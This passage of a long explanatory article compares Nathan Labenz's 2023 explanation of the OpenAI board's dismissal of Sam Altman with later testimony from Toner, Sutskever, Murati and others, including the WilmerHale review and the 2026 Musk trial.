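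Labenz did not think any of these reasons were good enough. He argued that even a weak case would have been better than none, and that the directors had lost more than 95 per cent of OpenAI's employees by not trying to persuade them. The directors did not fully explain themselves even to Shear, the chief executive they had just appointed. According to Mowshowitz, Shear's threat to leave unless the directors explained themselves did much to bring about the compromise that returned Altman to the company.

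Labenz also suggested that the directors should have thought harder about waiting, as he had done in 2022. But if he was right about Sutskever, they had less freedom to wait than he had, since they might have lost their majority within days.

### What he expected to follow

Labenz expected the board to get the opposite of what it wanted. It had used its one emergency power, and the leader it had tried to restrain would come back stronger. OpenAI's old system of control, which he considered flawed, would give way to one in which "momentum dominates" and nobody could easily stop the company. He also feared that the directors had turned much of the technology industry, including some of OpenAI's staff, against AI safety in general.

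Others were less certain of the outcome. Mowshowitz stressed that Altman did not clearly control the new board, and that D'Angelo, who remained on it, had already voted to dismiss him. Ten days after the dismissal, Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet* warned that the new directors and the promised investigation could still threaten Altman. Labenz's prediction about Altman's power held up better, since Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after the investigation ended.

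With the board weakened, Labenz saw OpenAI's employees as the last check on the company. They had just shown they could overrule its directors by threatening to leave, and they knew more than any outsider about what it was building. He told them they owed it to humanity to keep questioning the work, including the goal of AGI itself. If about 35 people, or 5 per cent of the staff, said publicly that something was wrong and were willing to resign over it, he expected the world to listen and governments perhaps to step in.

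There were reasons to doubt that employees would act as a check on the company. Labenz noted that they stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $90 billion, which gave them a motive to keep the company intact. Wiblin pointed out that they could act as a check only if they considered the company's direction part of their job, and many might prefer to focus on their own engineering work. But Wiblin did not think the crisis had proved that they would always side with growth, because the board had never given them an argument for slowing down.

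Employees would also need to know what their company was making. Labenz believed that information circulated freely inside OpenAI, but he had heard that Anthropic restricted its most sensitive research to those who needed it. That protects the research from spies and competitors, but it also means fewer employees can recognise when they should object.

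## What later testimony says about his explanation

When Labenz published his story, none of the directors who had dismissed Altman had explained why. Toner and Sutskever have since done so at length, partly under oath. They say the board could not rely on what Altman told it, much as Labenz had guessed. But they say the directors were prompted to act in the autumn of 2023 by complaints from Altman's own executives, which Labenz knew nothing about.

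### The denials and the law firm's review

In his December 2023 introduction for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin warned that everyone involved denied a specific dispute about safety, but he suggested that part of Labenz's explanation might still be right. He thought the directors might have doubted that OpenAI's leaders approached the work with enough seriousness or integrity, even if they didn't object to any particular safety decision. He was guessing, and admitted he had not caught up with the reporting, but the directors later said something close to this.

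WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board hired that month, interviewed dozens of people, including former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board had led to his dismissal, and that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.

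These findings count against the popular theory that the board dismissed Altman to slow OpenAI down. They barely weaken Labenz's explanation, because the list does not include what Altman told the directors. WilmerHale also concluded that the board's announcement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", gave the reasons accurately, so Labenz was right to take the phrase at face value.

The firm was more critical of how the directors acted. It found that they had the power to dismiss Altman but had rushed, had not made a full inquiry, and had given him no chance to answer their concerns. It concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Techlife News' *OpenAI Has Full Confidence in CEO Sam Altman After Investigation* (2024) quoted a joint statement in which Toner and McCauley responded that they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough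 oversight should be unacceptable".

### What Toner said in 2024

Toner gave her first long account that May, in The TED AI Show's *What really went down at OpenAI and the future of regulation* (2024). She said that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. According to Toner, the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter, and Altman had not told them that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. She also said that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well these worked, and that after she published the paper that compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, he had lied to other directors to get her off the board.

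The complaint about safety processes comes closest to what Labenz saw. If Altman was misinforming the board about safety, the director who took Labenz's concerns to the company was unlikely to uncover a problem. The ChatGPT example fits the timing of Labenz's story, since OpenAI launched it only weeks after his meeting. That autumn, the company had left one director without hands-on experience of GPT-4 and, by Toner's account, had not told the board about ChatGPT.

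Toner also described the gradual loss of trust that Labenz had imagined. She said that Altman could always give an innocent-sounding explanation for any one incident, but that after years of this, all four directors who dismissed him had concluded that they could not believe him. Her account contradicts Labenz's view that Altman was "probably" not lying.

Toner then said the board acted when it did because two executives had spoken to the directors about Altman in October 2023. They said that they could not trust him, that he was the wrong person to lead OpenAI to AGI, and that giving him feedback was pointless. They used the phrase "psychological abuse" and sent screenshots to support their claims. She added that both had since tried to play this down. Labenz had looked for a trigger in OpenAI's research and products, and his explanation does not cover how Altman treated the people who worked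 for him.

Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment. But Taylor and Summers replied for the new board after Toner and McCauley argued in the Economist that AI companies could not be trusted to govern themselves. They said the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman. Toner's main complaint, though, was that Altman had misled the directors, and the review's published summary does not contradict that.

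### What reporters found in 2025

In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey published an account of the dismissal, drawn from her book about OpenAI. It includes the later-reported incident most directly relevant to Labenz's story. According to the summary in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This conversation was probably late in the year, since OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August.

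This testimony is better evidence for Labenz's reading of "not consistently candid" than his own meeting is. It concerns the same unreleased model at about the same time, and it includes a statement Altman made to the directors, whereas Labenz could report only what one director had not done. It also corrects him a little, because directors who were discussing whether to approve particular changes to GPT-4 knew more about the model by then than the subtitle of his essay suggests.

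Hagey also reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and that Altman did not tell the board. According to Windows Central, an independent director heard about the test from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended. This is the kind of lapse Labenz had in mind, where the chief executive knows something important and the directors learn of it only by chance.

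Altman said he did not benefit from the $175 million Startup Fund. Even if that is true, his ownership of it mattered to directors who relied on him to have no financial stake in the company's decisions.

Zvi Mowshowitz called Hagey's article by far the best-researched account of the crisis. He dismissed the idea that the board had acted over AI safety as a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, Toner said that two published accounts, one of them a book by the journalist Karen Hao, were about right "in broad strokes". But these accounts are not fully independent, because much of the evidence traces back to Toner, Sutskever or Murati, who began to document Altman's behaviour before the dismissal.

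### The evidence under oath

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued the company, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft in 2024, accusing them of betraying the nonprofit mission. The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers used the events of 2023 to attack Altman's credibility. They therefore had a reason to draw out the testimony most damaging to him, but the witnesses were under oath and OpenAI's lawyers could question them too.

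In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had written a 52-page memo for the three independent directors after one of them, probably D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Most of the screenshots he used came from Murati. He combined many small pieces of evidence to give the directors the whole picture, which is how Labenz had supposed the case against Altman was built. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that Sutskever testified in court on 11 May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence.

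Sutskever fully believed what Murati told him, so he checked little of it and did not speak to several of the people whose experiences he described. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. Labenz had made much the same point to the director in 2022, when he urged them to try GPT-4 rather than trust anyone's summary. On the other hand, Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, so he had little to gain by making it look bad.

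In a recorded deposition, Toner said she was not surprised that nobody had told her about ChatGPT, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. "I was used to the board not being very informed about things," she said, and this led her to believe that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Labenz had drawn almost the same conclusion from a director's unfamiliarity with GPT-4. Toner also said that the methods of OpenAI's safety board had become "somewhat less slapdash" over time, which fits Labenz's impression that they started poorly and improved.

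Shivon Zilis, who left the board in 2023, testified that all the directors had voiced "extreme concern" that OpenAI launched ChatGPT without telling them. This was the first concern about Altman that she raised inside OpenAI. She also complained that WilmerHale had not told the public what really happened. Musk's lawyers represented her, and some of her answers differed from her earlier deposition, so her evidence deserves more caution than Toner's.

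Murati supported the complaint against Altman but not the board's response to it. In recorded testimony reported by Khaleej Times (*In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026), she said he told different people opposite things and had at times deceived her. But she wanted him back in November 2023 because she thought that OpenAI might fall apart and that the board had not followed a trustworthy process.

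Musk's lawyer began cross-examining Altman by asking whether he was completely trustworthy, and Altman answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. When told that people he had done business with had called him a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. Lopatto (2026) reports that Altman recalled being completely shocked by his dismissal and telling the directors that announcing it in a blog post would cause chaos.

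Brockman gives his account of the 72 hours after the dismissal in Farnam Street's interview *Greg Brockman*. He describes planning a replacement company called Phoenix at Altman's house the next morning, and says everything changed when Sutskever tweeted. His recollections help explain why the board lost, but not why it had stopped trusting Altman.

No director, executive or reporter appears to have mentioned Labenz's approach to the board when explaining the dismissal. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* quotes the reasons Toner gave under oath: Altman's honesty and candour, his resistance to oversight, his manipulation of board processes, and the two executives' concerns. They do not include a tester's complaint from the year before. Toner is still bound by confidentiality, so the omission does not prove that the meeting had no effect. However,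 nobody has confirmed that Labenz even "planted a seed".

### How his guesses about the trigger fared

Labenz's best guess, that a research breakthrough had influenced the board, was wrong. He interviewed Toner in 2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*, and she said that reports of a breakthrough called Q* influencing the board were "totally false". The directors knew about the research, which later produced OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, but they had received no letter from employees about it. Sutskever's testimony also counts against the guess. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, so he did not need a discovery to change his mind.

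Labenz was more accurate about the research. His essay had mentioned models that reason better by doing more computation before they answer, which is how o1 works.

Labenz was also right that the timing depended on the balance of votes on the board, but he had pictured independent directors waiting for Sutskever. Sutskever said that he himself had waited until enough directors had left that most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever came to her with his concerns. By then, she and her colleagues had been trying for some time to improve how the board worked with Altman.

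Labenz thought the directors acted in haste because they feared Sutskever would change his mind. Toner said they feared Altman would do everything he could to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything, while Sutskever blamed the haste on the board's inexperience.

The guess about DevDay is still unconfirmed, though it looks stronger than it did in 2023. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo, the model presented there, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. If so, that would be the lack of candour missing from the explanation. But Piedmont Exedra reports that the lawyer put this to an expert witness as something he still had to prove. Sutskever had raised the same matter in his memo, relying on Murati, but said in his deposition that he did not know whether the review had taken place.

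Labenz's suspicion about outside ventures was partly right. The directors objected to the Startup Fund because Altman had not told them he owned it, not because he had denied raising money. Zilis was also uneasy about a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had invested. But both men had disclosed their investment to the board, so this case is poor evidence of concealment.

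Toner's paper mattered more than Labenz had supposed, but only because of what happened afterward. She said that its contents had nothing to do with the dismissal, but that Altman had lied about it, which damaged the board's trust when the directors were already seriously discussing whether to remove him. Sutskever confirmed part of this, recalling that he had discussed her possible departure with Altman and had at one point supported it.

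Toner was advised not to speak during the investigation. She told Labenz in 2025 that she still had confidentiality obligations and that lawyers might compare her statements to find small inconsistencies. This somewhat supports Labenz's idea that legal caution kept the directors quiet, at least after the first few days.

### What became of his reasons for trusting OpenAI

The launch of ChatGPT was the first thing to restore Labenz's confidence in OpenAI, but it was also one of the directors' main examples of not being kept informed. Labenz may still have been right that the company was careful to try out its safeguards on a weaker model. But that care didn't mean the company had told its board about the launch, which Labenz had no way to observe. He had also checked Altman's public remarks about GPT-4 against his own testing and found them accurate, but this didn't show what Altman told the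 directors in private.

The Superalignment team was supposed to solve its problem in four years but lasted less than one. Its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, both left in May 2024, and Hetzner reports that OpenAI then disbanded the team. Leike said that management had not given the team the resources it had promised, and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Labenz had welcomed the deadline and the promised computing power because they gave the public something to hold OpenAI to. He was right in the limited sense that outsiders could see the company had given up the team long before the deadline.

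Labenz hoped that employees would act as a check, but he did not foresee that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a safety researcher, gave up his shares to be free to speak. Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity, that he had not known about the provision, and that it embarrassed him. Toner also told The TED AI Show that some employees had backed Altman's return in 2023 because they feared retaliation if he stayed in power. If she is right, the staff letter overstated how much employees trusted him, and speaking out was riskier than Labenz assumed.

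OpenAI created an anonymous whistleblower hotline for employees and contractors after the WilmerHale review. It is unclear whether this included unpaid testers like Labenz.

His prediction that Altman would emerge stronger was correct. By spring 2025, Murati had left and OpenAI had raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation. In October 2025 the company completed its conversion into a more conventional for-profit business, which Musk asked the court to undo. The nonprofit kept formal control through its right to appoint the company's directors. But the board also had formal control in November 2023, and Labenz feared that nobody would be able to use it again.

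Labenz became much more wary of OpenAI, less than two years after finding it hard to imagine "a much better game board". Introducing his interview with Toner for The Cognitive Revolution, he said she should keep reminding decision-makers in Washington that Altman "was not consistently candid with its board". He had puzzled over what those words meant in 2023, but now repeated them as fact. He also praised 12 former OpenAI team members who had filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit arguing that the nonprofit should not give up control at any price. And he took seriously a warning that OpenAI might one day keep its best models to itself and use them to automate AI research.
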